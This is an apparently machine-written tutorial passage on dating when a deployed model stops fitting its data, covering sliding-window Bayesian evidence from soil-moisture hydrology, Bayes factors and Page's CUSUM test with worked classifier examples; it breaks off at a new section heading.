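# Dating the onset of misfit in deployed AI models with sliding-window Bayesian evidence and likelihood-ratio tests

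## What does it mean to date the point at which a deployed model stops fitting its data?

Change-point analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with data whose behaviour changes at an unknown time. The tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the field's earliest results to Shewhart and Page, who worked on industrial quality control. The same problem now arises with deployed AI models. A hospital or bank trains a model on past records, tests it and deploys it, and some time later its predictions stop matching what happens. The model no longer fits its data in the sense that the outcomes have become improbable under its predictions, judged against a stated reference such as its error rate in testing. A model that errs one time in ten still fits if it erred that often when its makers approved it. Dating the misfit means estimating which observation was the first affected.

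Practitioners find it hard to tell when a model stops fitting its data. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant in one of three monitoring workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2025 asked how to detect when a model becomes stale. Many operators are not set up to look. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

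### Predictions in a stream

A deployed model's predictions can be checked only once their labels, the records of the right answers, arrive. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a finite delay, or after an indefinite delay. Long delays are common. A bank may confirm a fraud only when a customer complains or a chargeback comes in, and a lender learns of a default months after making the loan, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. Some labels never arrive, and the model itself can be the cause. When a lender's model rejects applicants, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. Prati and de Faria (2026) warn in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed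 Labels* that an error rate computed only on labelled cases can then be biased.

Language models can be monitored in the same way once their exchanges are turned into a time-ordered series of numbers. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes recording each exchange (the prompt, the response and any feedback) and reducing it to a score for, say, reliability or safety.

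Because labels arrive late, every labelled case has both a prediction time and a label arrival time. If loan outcomes take six months and an analyst plots errors by arrival time, the misfit will appear to begin six months later than it did. Sorting cases by prediction time fixes this, but it doesn't correct for some labels taking longer to arrive than others. In fraud detection, fraudulent transactions are labelled quickly, while most genuine ones are labelled only after a fixed period, so fraud is overrepresented among the newest transactions that have labels.

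### An example in numbers

Suppose someone eventually checks every prediction a classifier makes, recording a 1 for an error and a 0 for a correct answer. The probability of an error is 10 per cent for each of the first 1,000 labelled cases and 20 per cent from the 1,001st on, and cases are independent of one another. The person monitoring the classifier sees the string of zeros and ones and knows the 10 per cent rate from testing. They want to find out that the change came at case 1,001, and they usually don't know the new error rate either.

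The first observation generated under the changed conditions is the *onset*, or changepoint, written T. Here T is 1,001.

Suppose the ten latest cases contain three errors. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. At an error rate of 10 per cent, a particular sequence of three errors and seven correct answers has probability 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.00048. At 20 per cent it has probability 0.2³ × 0.8⁷, or about 0.0017. Dividing the larger number by the smaller gives the *likelihood ratio*, so the data are about 3.5 times as probable if the rate has doubled as they are if it is still 10 per cent. Both hypotheses here specify an exact rate. When a model has uncertain parameters, one can average the likelihood over their possible values. Doing this on a moving window of recent data gives the windowed evidence that hydrologists use.

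A ratio of 3.5 is weak evidence. If we divide the first thousand cases, all of them healthy, into a hundred blocks of ten, about seven blocks will contain three or more errors by chance. A crude monitor might check each block as it fills and raise an alarm at three or more errors. The case at which it raises the alarm is the *alarm time*, N. If N comes before T, the alarm is a *false alarm*. If N comes at T or after, N − T is the *detection delay*.

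The usual measure of how often the crude monitor raises false alarms is the *average run length*, which *On Robustness of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2015) defines as the average number of observations before a false alarm when there is no change. The probability of a false alarm is a less useful measure because, for most monitors, it depends on how long the healthy period lasts. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) notes that this probability can come arbitrarily close to one if the onset is late enough.

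For the three-error rule, the average run length is about 142 cases, so the monitor will almost certainly have raised a false alarm well before case 1,000. Once the error rate has doubled, the monitor takes about 30 cases on average to raise an alarm. Requiring five errors in ten increases the average run length to about 6,100 cases, but it also increases the average delay to roughly 300. Better rules exist, but they all face the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

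### Whether, when and what

Whether the classifier's error rate has risen, at which case it rose, and what caused the rise are three separate questions. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) makes a similar distinction, separating drift detection (whether drift has occurred) from drift understanding (when, how and where).

An alarm is only an imperfect sign of whether a change has occurred. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) explains that when an alarm sounds, nobody knows whether it is false, and that even a genuine alarm shows only that some change came earlier, not when. The example shows why a fast monitor, which is meant to keep N close to T, does not necessarily give a good date.

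Suppose the three-error rule raises an alarm at case 1,010, only nine cases after the misfit began. The watcher has just ten unusual cases to go on, and healthy data produce such a group 7 per cent of the time. The misfit may have begun at case 1,001 or a few dozen cases earlier, or it may not have begun yet, in which case the alarm is false. Ten cases are also too few to estimate the new error rate, and without that estimate there is little to compare the old rate with.

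Suppose the five-error rule raises an alarm at case 1,300, which is 300 cases too late to be a good warning. Those 300 cases contain about 60 errors, where the old rate would have produced about 30, an excess of nearly six standard deviations. The change is now beyond serious doubt and the new rate is known fairly well, so the watcher can go back through the cases and test each possible onset. The online notebook *Change-Point Problems* (2011) gives the standard calculation. It divides the probability of the data if the old behaviour held up to some point and the new behaviour after it by their probability if nothing changed. The onset with the highest ratio can be much earlier than the alarm.

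However, waiting does not make the date exact. Onsets at cases 991 and 1,001 imply different error rates only for the ten cases from 991 to 1,000, and later data cannot add to those ten. The realistic aim is a short list of dates. In *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) build sets of candidate dates designed to contain the true onset with a stated probability, provided the alarm is genuine. They prove that the expected size of such a set stays bounded in the long run, under suitable conditions on the strength of the change and the detection delay.

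### What can change

The causes of misfit fall into three broad groups. The model can change, because its developer updates it or alters the software around it. The users can change, and bring different requests. The world can also change, so that the same request has a different right answer. For language models, the causes Xie lists include shifting prompts, new user populations, updated models and changes in the document collections a system retrieves from.

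In machine learning, *covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of the inputs a model receives, p(x), while the relation of inputs to outcomes, p(y | x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Concept shift*, also called concept drift, is a change in p(y | x). Dolin and colleagues give the example of new medical guidelines that change the correct label for a given patient even though the patients are the same.

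Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to separate than the symbols suggest. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when new inputs fall where there were no old ones. For example, if the training data contain no night images, there is no old relation between night images and their labels to compare with the new one. A model update is neither kind of shift, because it changes only the predictions and leaves the inputs and correct answers as they were.

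The error rate is not enough to distinguish these three kinds of change. Suppose the classifier errs on 5 per cent of routine cases and 30 per cent of difficult ones, and one case in five is difficult. Its overall error rate is 10 per cent. If pure covariate shift raises the share of difficult cases to three in five, the overall rate becomes 20 per cent, although the classifier is no worse at either kind. A faulty update that doubled the errors on every kind of case would also raise the rate to 20 per cent, as would a suitable change in the right answers, so all three could produce the same string of zeros and ones with the same onset.

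The inputs can also shift while the model keeps predicting well, so Dolin and colleagues test separately for a change in the data and a loss of performance. Some shifts in the recorded inputs don't reflect real changes. Leest and colleagues describe a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening may fall because subscribers are listening less, or because a fault in joining two database tables fills the activity column with zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The two shifts can look the same in the data, but a real drop in listening may call for retraining the model, while the fault calls for fixing the table.

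### What a date is for

The date of onset is often the best clue to the cause of a misfit, since the error rate alone does not reveal it. If the misfit began at case 1,001, and that case arrived an hour after a software release, engineers would suspect the release first. The date is less useful when it is imprecise. If the onset could be anywhere from case 800 to case 1,200, and both the release and a public holiday fall in that range, the estimate does little to help engineers choose between them.

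The onset date also determines which decisions need review. If the classifier's onset is dated to 1,300 instead of 1,001, about 300 decisions from the bad period escape review, some 60 of them wrong. If it is dated to 700, reviewers spend time on 300 decisions made while the model still fit. Because the two errors have different consequences, it can make sense to bound the onset from one side only. Saha and Ramdas observe that a manufacturer mostly wants a safe lower bound, a point before which everything is sound, so that it can isolate and inspect what came later. Someone retraining a model wants an upper bound, after which all the data reflect the new conditions.

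### The cause and its effects keep different dates

A monitor can detect only the effects of a cause, and the period when those effects show in the data may differ from the period when the cause is active. Better statistics cannot remove this difficulty. For example, a soil-moisture model that leaves out melting snow goes wrong because of the melt, but the modelled soil may stay too dry for weeks after the last snow has gone.

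In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts issued in 2020 by a widely used model that flags patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. The model flagged 9 per cent of patients per day both in the week before that case and in the week of it, then 11, 15, 21 and 23 per cent over the following four weeks. A monitor set to react at 20 per cent would have pointed to the third week after the virus arrived. The University of Michigan paused the alerts at about that stage, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The model may not have been misfitting at all, however. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and the hospitals had cancelled elective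 surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards. The figures therefore date only a rise in alerts, some weeks after an event whose own date is known.

A software bug can also take effect later than its release, and at a different time for each user. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug in its coding assistant that went live on 26 March and that engineers fixed on 10 April. The bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive, but only in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. It would have caused no misfit for a user who never left a session idle that long. For any other user, the misfit began with the first session resumed after a long enough break, on or after 26 March, and a perfect statistical method applied to that user's record would have returned the date of that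 session.

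## How does sliding-window Bayesian model evidence find a period of misfit?

Some models fit their data for most of the year but fail for a few weeks at a time, as a soil-moisture model does if it leaves out melting snow. In *Diagnosis of model-structural errors with a sliding time-window Bayesian analysis*, Hsueh, Guthke and colleagues (2021) look for such weeks in a long record without specifying beforehand what the model lacks. They slide a window along the record, calculate at each position how probable the data inside it are under the model, and compare the result with the values expected if the model were correct. A run of unusually low values marks a period of misfit, and the start of the run is a candidate for the onset.

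### Evidence inside one window

A soil-moisture model has parameters that nobody knows exactly, such as how much water the soil holds when saturated and how quickly water passes through it. Before looking at the data, the modeller chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values these parameters might have. Any one set of values, θ, produces a predicted series, and an assumption about measurement noise turns the gap between prediction and data into a likelihood, p(D | θ, M), where D stands for the data and M for the model. *Model evidence*, or marginal likelihood, is the average of this likelihood over the prior:

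p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

Suppose the classifier from the running example has an error rate of either 10 or 20 per cent, with equal prior probability. Ten cases with three errors have a likelihood of 0.00048 at the lower rate and 0.0017 at the higher one. The evidence is the mean of these two likelihoods, about 0.0011.

The soil model has fifteen uncertain parameters, and Hsueh and colleagues estimate its integral by brute force. They draw N sets of parameter values from the prior, run the model once with each, work out the likelihood of the data for every run and take the mean:

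p(D | M) ≈ (1/N) × [p(D | θ₁, M) + p(D | θ₂, M) + … + p(D | θ_N, M)]

The likelihood function treats the noise as Gaussian and independent from day to day, so a run's likelihood shrinks fast as its squared errors add up, and poor runs contribute almost nothing to the mean likelihood. The evidence is high only when a fair share of the parameter sets in the prior come close to the data; one excellent set among thousands of bad ones is not enough. The evidence therefore penalises flexibility as well as poor fit, because a model that could have produced almost any data gives little probability to the data observed.

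*Windowed evidence* is the same calculation using only the w most recent observations. The first window covers observations 1 to w, the next covers 2 to w + 1, and so on, which gives n − w + 1 values for a record of n observations. Each model run covers the whole record, so moving the window changes only which observations enter the likelihood and requires no new runs. The same likelihoods also show which parameter values fit best at each position.

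### What counts as low

The evidence for a window means little by itself, because it depends on how much data the window contains. Keeley and Shafieloo (2021), in *On The Distribution of Bayesian Evidences*, simulated measurements of supernovae and galaxy clustering and found that the log evidence of a correct model was typically about −1,537 for 3,058 data points and −760 for 1,530, or roughly minus half the number of points. A longer window will therefore have lower evidence than a shorter one, even if the model is good.

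Hsueh and colleagues build a *reference distribution* from the model's own output. They treat one of the N simulated series as the record and calculate its windowed evidence at every position, using all the other runs so that the series cannot be matched with itself. They repeat this with other simulated series until the spread of values at each position is stable. These are the values to expect when the model is correct and only the parameters and the noise are uncertain. They call the model "quasi-true" in a window if the evidence for the real data lies within the spread, and conclude that the model is in error there if the evidence lies below it.

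Each window position needs its own reference. In the soil study, the reference values were more spread out later in the record because differences between parameter sets affected the predictions more. A value that suggested misfit in the first month could therefore be normal in the sixth.

The simulated series must also resemble real data in everything except the fault. In *The Four Ways to Consider Measurement Noise in Bayesian Model Selection*, Reuschen, Nowak and Guthke (2021) consider whether to include noise in the model, the data, both or neither, and find only the last two options logically consistent. The reference needs the same consistency. If the likelihood allows for noise but the simulated series contain none, those series will fit too well, the reference will be too high, and windows of noisy real data will fail the test even when there is no misfit. With Gaussian noise, the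 gap could approach half a unit of log evidence per observation, or ten units in a 20-day window. Hsueh and her co-authors describe their reference as covering both measurement noise and parameter uncertainty.

Cosmologists had already used the idea on whole datasets. *Consistency tests in cosmology using relative entropy* (2018) draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them and compares the observed evidence with the evidence from the simulated data. Keeley and Shafieloo do much the same, but simulate from one fixed set of parameter values. The hydrologists added the moving window, which makes it possible to date the misfit.

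### The shape of a misfit

Windowed evidence can locate only the *effect period*, when the misfit shows in the data, not the *error period*, when the process missing from the model is active.

Suppose the window is w days long, the effect period lasts L days, and the model cannot fit the data from that period. The evidence starts high and begins to fall when the first affected day enters the window. It stays low, then rises as the affected days leave, and returns to its old level about w days after the last affected day. The dip therefore lasts L + w days, and subtracting w from its length gives the length of the effect. For example, a 30-day dip with a 20-day window means ten days of misfit. This rule holds whether the window is longer or shorter than the effect.

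The onset can be dated without such a subtraction. If each value is plotted at the last day of its window, the dip begins on the day the effect begins, because the window ending that day is the first to include an affected observation.

The parameters can often adapt, contrary to the assumption above, and then the evidence recovers in the middle of the misfit. Once the window lies wholly inside the effect period, all its data come from the changed conditions, and a different set of parameter values may fit them well. This is called *parameter compensation*. These values may be wrong for the soil, but the evidence still rises because it averages the likelihood over the whole prior. Compensation fails when the window straddles the boundary, because no single set of values fits both the old and new conditions. The fit is worst when about half the window is affected. It then improves as more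 of the data come from the changed conditions, which the adapted values fit.

The curve then has two dips, one at each edge of the effect period, with a recovery in between. Hsueh and colleagues call the recovery "somewhat dangerous" because an analyst may mistake it for the end of the effect period. A second dip soon afterwards shows that the effect had continued. A window at least twice as long as the effect period avoids the problem, since unaffected days always make up at least half of its data and adapting to the affected days no longer improves the overall fit.

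A change that never reverses has no second dip. A model flexible enough to compensate would show one dip around the onset and then look healthy again, with different parameter values. Those values would be the only remaining sign, which is a good reason to follow the authors' advice and look at them in every window. They suggest that if the values shift and the fit recovers, the structure of the model is probably adequate and the modeller should ask why a supposedly constant property of the soil is changing. If the values run up against the limits of the prior, or do not respond at all, the model is probably missing a process. (A deployed neural network with fixed weights cannot compensate in this way, so evidence has to mean something different there.)

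### Tests on soil moisture

The team tried the method on a model of water moving down through soil at a site near Lake Taupo in New Zealand. They used 900,000 parameter sets and built the reference from 30,000 of the simulated series. The data were daily pressure readings at a depth of 0.4 metres, and the windows were 5, 10, 15 and 20 days long. For the reference, they kept the effective number of parameter sets behind each estimate at 200 or more. They were reasonably less strict with the real data, because when hardly any parameter set fits, the evidence is low and its exact value doesn't matter.

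They began with synthetic records in which they had planted faults at known dates. On a record with no fault, the curve stayed inside the reference range at all four window lengths, although the 5-day curve fluctuated a lot.

In the first faulty record, the soil had a second system of larger pores on days 31 to 40, 81 to 90 and 161 to 170. The model had no such pores. The difference showed only when water ran through them, so the first two faults took effect when it rained on days 32 and 82.

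| | First fault | Second fault |
|---|---|---|
| Error period begins | day 31 | day 81 |
| Rain makes it visible | day 32 | day 82 |
| 20-day curve turns down | day 33 | day 83 |
| 20-day curve leaves the reference range | about day 40 | about day 100 |

An analyst who dated the misfit from the downturn would be one day late for the effect and two for the cause, while one who used the first window to fail the test would be about eight days late in one case and 18 in the other. The test therefore establishes that the dip is more than chance, but the date has to be found by following the dip back to where it started. The authors do this by eye. They give no rule for choosing the turning point and no margin of error, and two people could well choose different days on a jagged curve. When measuring the second dip, the authors themselves put its start at day 82, not day 83.

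That dip ran from day 82 to day 111. Subtracting the window's length leaves nine days, slightly less than the 10 to 15 days over which they say the misfit was visible.

The shorter windows, of 5 and 10 days, did worse than one might expect. Their curves dropped a little but stayed inside the reference range throughout, so the test missed a real misfit lasting 10 days or more. The measurement noise was about as large as the misfit, and a few days of data were not enough to separate the two. The parameters also compensated for the misfit. In the 10-day window, the evidence fell, recovered inside the effect period and fell again, while two parameters that govern how tightly the soil holds water rose and then came back down.

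For the second record, the model's input was wrong because the weather station had recorded rain that never fell on the site. The team removed the rain on days 36 to 40, 89 to 90 and 166 to 170. The second error lasted two days, but the modelled soil stayed too wet for 13 days because soil stores water. The subtraction rule gives the same length, since the dip in the 20-day window lasted 33 days and 33 − 20 = 13. In the 10-day window, the recovery between the two dips lasted three days. This recovery should last L − w, so L is again 13 days. The third error did not show up at any window length because little rain was removed.

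The third record combined both faults, timed so that they partly cancelled. Larger pores let water reach greater depths faster, much as rain does, so they partly made up for the missing rain.

The curve depends on the net misfit, which for a time was smaller than the two faults would have caused separately. Between days 30 and 70 the effects followed one another, and the 10-day window separated them while longer windows merged them into a single dip. From day 80 the effects overlapped. The 10-day curve began to recover on day 86, two days earlier than the theory predicts. The subtraction rule gave a duration of seven days, but this is only how long the combined misfit was large, not how long either effect lasted.

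On the real readings, the 20-day curve fell outside the reference range on days 34 to 53, 75 to 96 and 105 to 128. The dip that began shortly after day 100 lasted 14 days in the 10-day window and about 24 in the 20-day window, so subtracting the window length gives about four days of misfit in both cases. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows the true dates. The authors also suspect that several short errors overlap there, and on the synthetic record subtraction gave too short a period when errors overlapped. Their explanation of the misfit is more convincing than their dates for it. The evidence tended to drop when dry soil suddenly became wet, and they conclude that the model handles drying much better than wetting. They also count a dip on days 160 to 170 as a sign of error, though it stayed within a very wide reference range. They base this on the shape of the curve, since the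 formal test did not reject the model.

### A likelihood-ratio test without a rival

Hsueh and colleagues call their procedure a likelihood-ratio test. Such a test normally compares two hypotheses, but theirs compares a single model's evidence for the observed data with its evidence for simulated data. A more usual name would be a goodness-of-fit test with evidence as the test statistic.

Rejecting a model whenever p(D | M) is small implicitly tests it against a rival that makes every dataset equally probable. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about two hypotheses that each give a definite probability to every possible dataset. For a given rate of false alarms, the test most likely to detect that the second hypothesis is true rejects the first when the likelihood ratio, the data's probability under the second divided by its probability under the first,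 is large enough. If the second hypothesis makes every dataset equally probable, this ratio is large when p(D | M) is small. The test is therefore best at detecting data that have lost all structure, and few real faults produce such data.

The *Bayes factor* is the evidence for one model divided by the evidence for another on the same data, p(D | M₁) / p(D | M₀), so it requires a specified alternative model. Fowlie (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors*, points out that averaging over a model's parameters gives a single probability for each dataset, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies. Among all tests with the same expected false-alarm rate, the Bayes factor has the highest expected power, with both expectations taken over the priors. The prior on the alternative model's parameters therefore expresses which changes the analyst most wants to detect.

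Comparing a model with a specific rival can reveal misfit that testing the model alone would miss. Keeley and Shafieloo simulated data from three models of dark energy, two of them quite similar. When they generated data from one of the similar pair and tested the other against its own reference distribution, the tested model's evidence fell outside the 95 per cent level in only 11 or 12 per cent of simulations. On the same data, the Bayes factor preferred the true model every time. *Consistency tests in cosmology using relative entropy* reports a similar case with real supernova data. A curved universe without dark energy was acceptable when judged by its own evidence, but a direct comparison favoured the standard model by a log evidence ratio of about 4.7.

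The Bayes factor has the opposite weakness, since it favours one model even when both are wrong. Keeley and Shafieloo compared two models on noisier simulated data generated by a third. In 10 per cent of cases, the Bayes factor exceeded 100 in favour of one of the two, which counts as very strong evidence on the Jeffreys scale, a common guide to interpreting Bayes factors. They recommend simulating the spread of the Bayes factor too, for each dataset and pair of models, instead of relying on a fixed scale. The Bayes factor also requires a rival model, which a hydrologist cannot write down without some idea of what the current model lacks.

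### The classifier with a window of 100

The running example shows both approaches at work. The classifier's error rate is 10 per cent up to case 1,000 and 20 per cent from case 1,001, and the window covers the latest 100 cases. Let M₀ be the model in which the error rate is exactly 10 per cent. Let M₁ be the model in which the rate is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable beforehand. For a window with k errors in a particular order,

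p(D | M₀) = 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

p(D | M₁) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ dθ = 1 / [101 × C(100, k)]

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to arrange k errors among 100 cases. The second formula has a simple reading. Under M₁ all 101 possible error counts are equally probable, and so are all the arrangements of a given count. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the Bayes factor for an unknown rate over the old one.

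| Errors in the window | Bayes factor, M₁ over M₀ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 0.3 |
| 17 | 0.9 |
| 18 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 8.5 |

Before the onset, an average window has ten errors, and the data favour the old rate by about 13 to 1. After it, each step replaces a case that has a 10 per cent chance of error with one that has a 20 per cent chance, so the expected count rises by one error every ten cases, reaching 17 after 70 cases and 18 after 80. On average, then, the Bayes factor passes 1 some 70 to 80 cases after the onset, near case 1,075. Chance can move this crossing a long way, because the count in a window near the crossing has a standard deviation of nearly four errors, about as many as the change adds in 40 cases. Even when every case in the window is from the bad period, the factor is still below 1 more than a quarter of the time.

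The analyst also can't tell from the crossing where in the window the change took place. Both formulas depend only on the number of errors, so 15 errors bunched at the end of the window give the same result as 15 spread evenly. To find the onset, the analyst would need a rival model in which the error rate changes partway through the window.

A prior that favours plausible error rates shortens the delay. The uniform prior puts most of its probability on rates nobody expects, such as 60 or 80 per cent. If M₁ allows only rates between 10 and 30 per cent, the Bayes factor passes 1 at 15 errors, or about 50 cases after the onset. Part of that gain comes from accepting more false alarms. In healthy windows, 7 per cent have 15 or more errors, but only 1 per cent have the 18 or more needed under the uniform prior.

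If the analyst has only M₁ and tests it against its own reference distribution, as in the hydrological method, the doubling of the error rate gives no signal, because M₁ can compensate for any constant rate. Each simulated series begins with a rate drawn from the uniform prior, so every count from 0 to 100 errors is equally likely. The evidence is lowest at 50 errors and rises towards 0 and towards 100. A window with ten errors has higher evidence than 78 per cent of the simulated windows, and one with 20 errors has higher evidence than 58 per cent, so neither is near the lower tail. A window with 90 errors also passes, since it has exactly the same evidence as one with ten. Only windows with 48 to 52 errors fall in the lowest 5 per cent. They look most like tosses of a fair coin, which is the structureless rival implied by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

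The same test works on M₀. With the error rate fixed at 10 per cent, evidence falls as errors increase, and the lowest 5 per cent of the reference distribution corresponds to windows with 16 or more errors. The expected count reaches 16 about 60 cases after the onset. Testing a model against its own simulations can therefore reveal a change, provided the model rules out some possible data. The soil model had wide priors, but the physics of water flow still ruled out many pressure series.

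### Threshold, false alarms and later work

The method is retrospective. The subtraction rule needs a dip that has ended, and Hsueh and colleagues ask for a record that contains the whole effect period, with separate effects further apart than the window length. If a deployed model began to fail last week and is still failing, its record does not yet contain the whole period. An operator could still test the latest window each day by computing its evidence, which uses only past data, but would lack the completed dip needed to read the curve.

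They also leave the threshold to the user. They advise running the analysis on a simulated series without faults, seeing how low the curve drops, and ignoring any drop in the real series that stays above that level. They also recommend trying several window lengths, because in their experiments the signal from a real misfit grew much stronger with longer windows, while chance excursions did not. This is sensible, but the user still does not know how often a sound model would fail the test.

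The false-alarm rate can be high because the method tests many windows. In the classifier example, a healthy window has 16 or more errors, and so fails, about 4 per cent of the time. The first 1,000 cases contain 901 windows of 100, so about 36 of them should fail on average before anything has changed. Ten windows that do not overlap already have a one-in-three chance of producing at least one failure, and the windows in between raise that chance. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so treating them as independent would give the wrong overall rate.

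The analyst could estimate the missing rate from the simulated series with little extra work, because each series is a complete record with its own curve. The analyst would note how far into the lower tail each curve falls at its worst point, then set the threshold so that only 5 per cent of the series cross it anywhere. This would control false alarms over a record of fixed length, but not for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

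The group later used the windows for prediction. In *Optimized Predictive Coverage by Averaging Time-Windowed Bayesian Distributions*, Hsueh, Guthke and colleagues (2024) address the overconfidence of an imperfect model fitted to a long record. They fit the parameters separately in each window and average the results into one wider predictive distribution, choosing the window length w so that the prediction intervals cover the data as well as possible. In two soil-moisture cases, this gave better coverage than a conventional Bayesian fit. The averaging makes forecasts allow for periods of misfit but does not date those periods, and a window length that gives good coverage may not be good for finding an onset.

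## How does a sequential likelihood-ratio test detect a change, and what date does it give?

The hydrologists judge each window separately, so their false alarms add up as the record grows. A sequential test keeps one running total of the evidence for a change and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The best-known is the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Unlike the hydrological test, it requires the analyst to state how the data behave after the change as well as before it. But it limits false alarms over the whole stream and gives a date with each alarm.

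### A running sum with a reset

In the running example, a classifier's error rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent at case 1,001. Suppose for now that the analyst knows both rates and lacks only the date. Take any candidate onset k. The cases before k have the same probability whether the rate changed at k or never changed, so they cancel, and the likelihood ratio depends only on the cases from k to the latest one, n. Each error multiplies the ratio by 0.2/0.1, or 2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. In natural logarithms, each error adds 0.693 and each correct answer subtracts 0.118. Write ℓᵢ for the contribution of case i. Since nobody knows k, Page's statistic uses the candidate with the largest total:

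Wₙ = max over k of (ℓₖ + ℓₖ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ)

This looks like a search that gets longer with every case. But a new case adds the same amount to the total of every existing candidate, so it never changes their order. The leading candidate can lose its place only to a newcomer, an onset at the next case, which has no evidence yet and therefore a total of zero. The whole search reduces to one line:

Wₙ = max(Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ, 0)

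Whenever the sum would fall below zero, it resets to zero and the count starts again. One error takes it from zero to 0.693, and six correct answers in a row bring it back. Here is a possible stretch around the onset, starting from a sum of zero:

| Case | Outcome | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 998 | error | 0.693 |
| 999 to 1,003 | five correct | 0.104 |
| 1,004 | correct | 0 (reset) |
| 1,005 | error | 0.693 |
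| 1,006 | correct | 0.575 |
| 1,007 | error | 1.269 |

If the sum then climbs to the threshold without touching zero again, the leading candidate at the alarm is case 1,005, the first after the last reset. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that maximising over k amounts to inserting the maximum-likelihood estimate of the onset. To give a date, the test therefore only has to store the time of the last reset. The algorithm in Gustafsson and Wahlberg's (2005) lecture slides, *Change detection methods for change in the mean*, saves the time of each reset as a "possible estimate of change time".

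In the table, the date is four cases late because the first four cases from the bad period happened to be correct. The date can also be early, because chance errors keep the sum above zero about two-thirds of the time before the onset. If the sum is above zero at case 1,000 and does not return to zero before the alarm, the date falls in the healthy period. *Bias of Estimator of Change Point Detected by a CUSUM Procedure* (Wu, 2004) derives a formula for the average error of the last-reset date, given that the alarm is genuine and assuming a high threshold and a late onset.

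The last reset is the maximum-likelihood date only if the two rates in the sum are correct. If they aren't, it is better to estimate the date separately after the alarm. *A self-starting CUSUM chart combined with a maximum likelihood estimator* studies a chart that learns the healthy behaviour as it runs. In its experiments, a separate maximum-likelihood estimate of the date had less bias and a smaller standard error than the date from the chart.

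### How long the alarm takes

Before the change, the average contribution of a case is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118, or about −0.037, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change it is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044, and the sum tends to climb. With a threshold of log 1,000, which is 6.91, the climb takes about 6.91/0.044, or roughly 155 cases. The general rule is

detection delay ≈ log threshold / information per observation

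The threshold is the likelihood ratio that triggers the alarm, which is 1,000 here. The information per observation is the average log-likelihood ratio of a case after the change, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one.

The rule is an approximation for high thresholds. The true average in this example, starting from zero, is nearer 140 cases, because the sum can't fall below zero, which limits how much an unlucky start can delay the alarm. Single runs also vary a great deal. Xie, Zou and colleagues show a simulated series whose mean shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a log threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the shift, while the rule gives about 400. With a log threshold of 1, there was a false alarm at observation 112.

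The delay depends much more on the size of the change than on the threshold. The table gives the delay calculated from the rule for several new error rates, using a sum designed for each rate and a threshold of log 1,000.

| New error rate | Information per case | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.0021 | 3,300 cases |
| 15% | 0.012 | 565 cases |
| 20% | 0.044 | 155 cases |
| 30% | 0.154 | 45 cases |

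Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000, by contrast, only doubles the delay.

A threshold of log 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 cases. This bound is loose for CUSUM, whose actual average run length in the example is above 30,000. The opening section's rule of five errors in a block of ten has an average run length of about 6,100 cases and takes about 300 cases to react to a change. With its threshold lowered to give the same average run length, CUSUM reacts in about 100. The block rule discards each block after checking it, whereas CUSUM carries earlier evidence forward as long as the sum stays above zero.

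### What the optimality results promise

No rule with a given average run length has the shortest delay for every possible onset, so in 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing rules by their worst case. This is the expected delay at the least favourable onset, after the least favourable data before it. CUSUM's worst case occurs when its sum is zero at the time of the change. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) summarises two results about this measure. Lorden showed that, as the required average run length grows, the fraction by which any rule could improve on CUSUM's worst-case delay shrinks to zero. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at every average run length.

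The theorem assumes independent observations and exact knowledge of both distributions. It covers only the alarm time N, not the estimated onset, so a rule could match CUSUM's delay and give a worse date, or no date at all. Raising the threshold delays the alarm but may not improve the date, which changes only if the sum returns to zero between the old alarm time and the new one.

### When the new error rate is unknown

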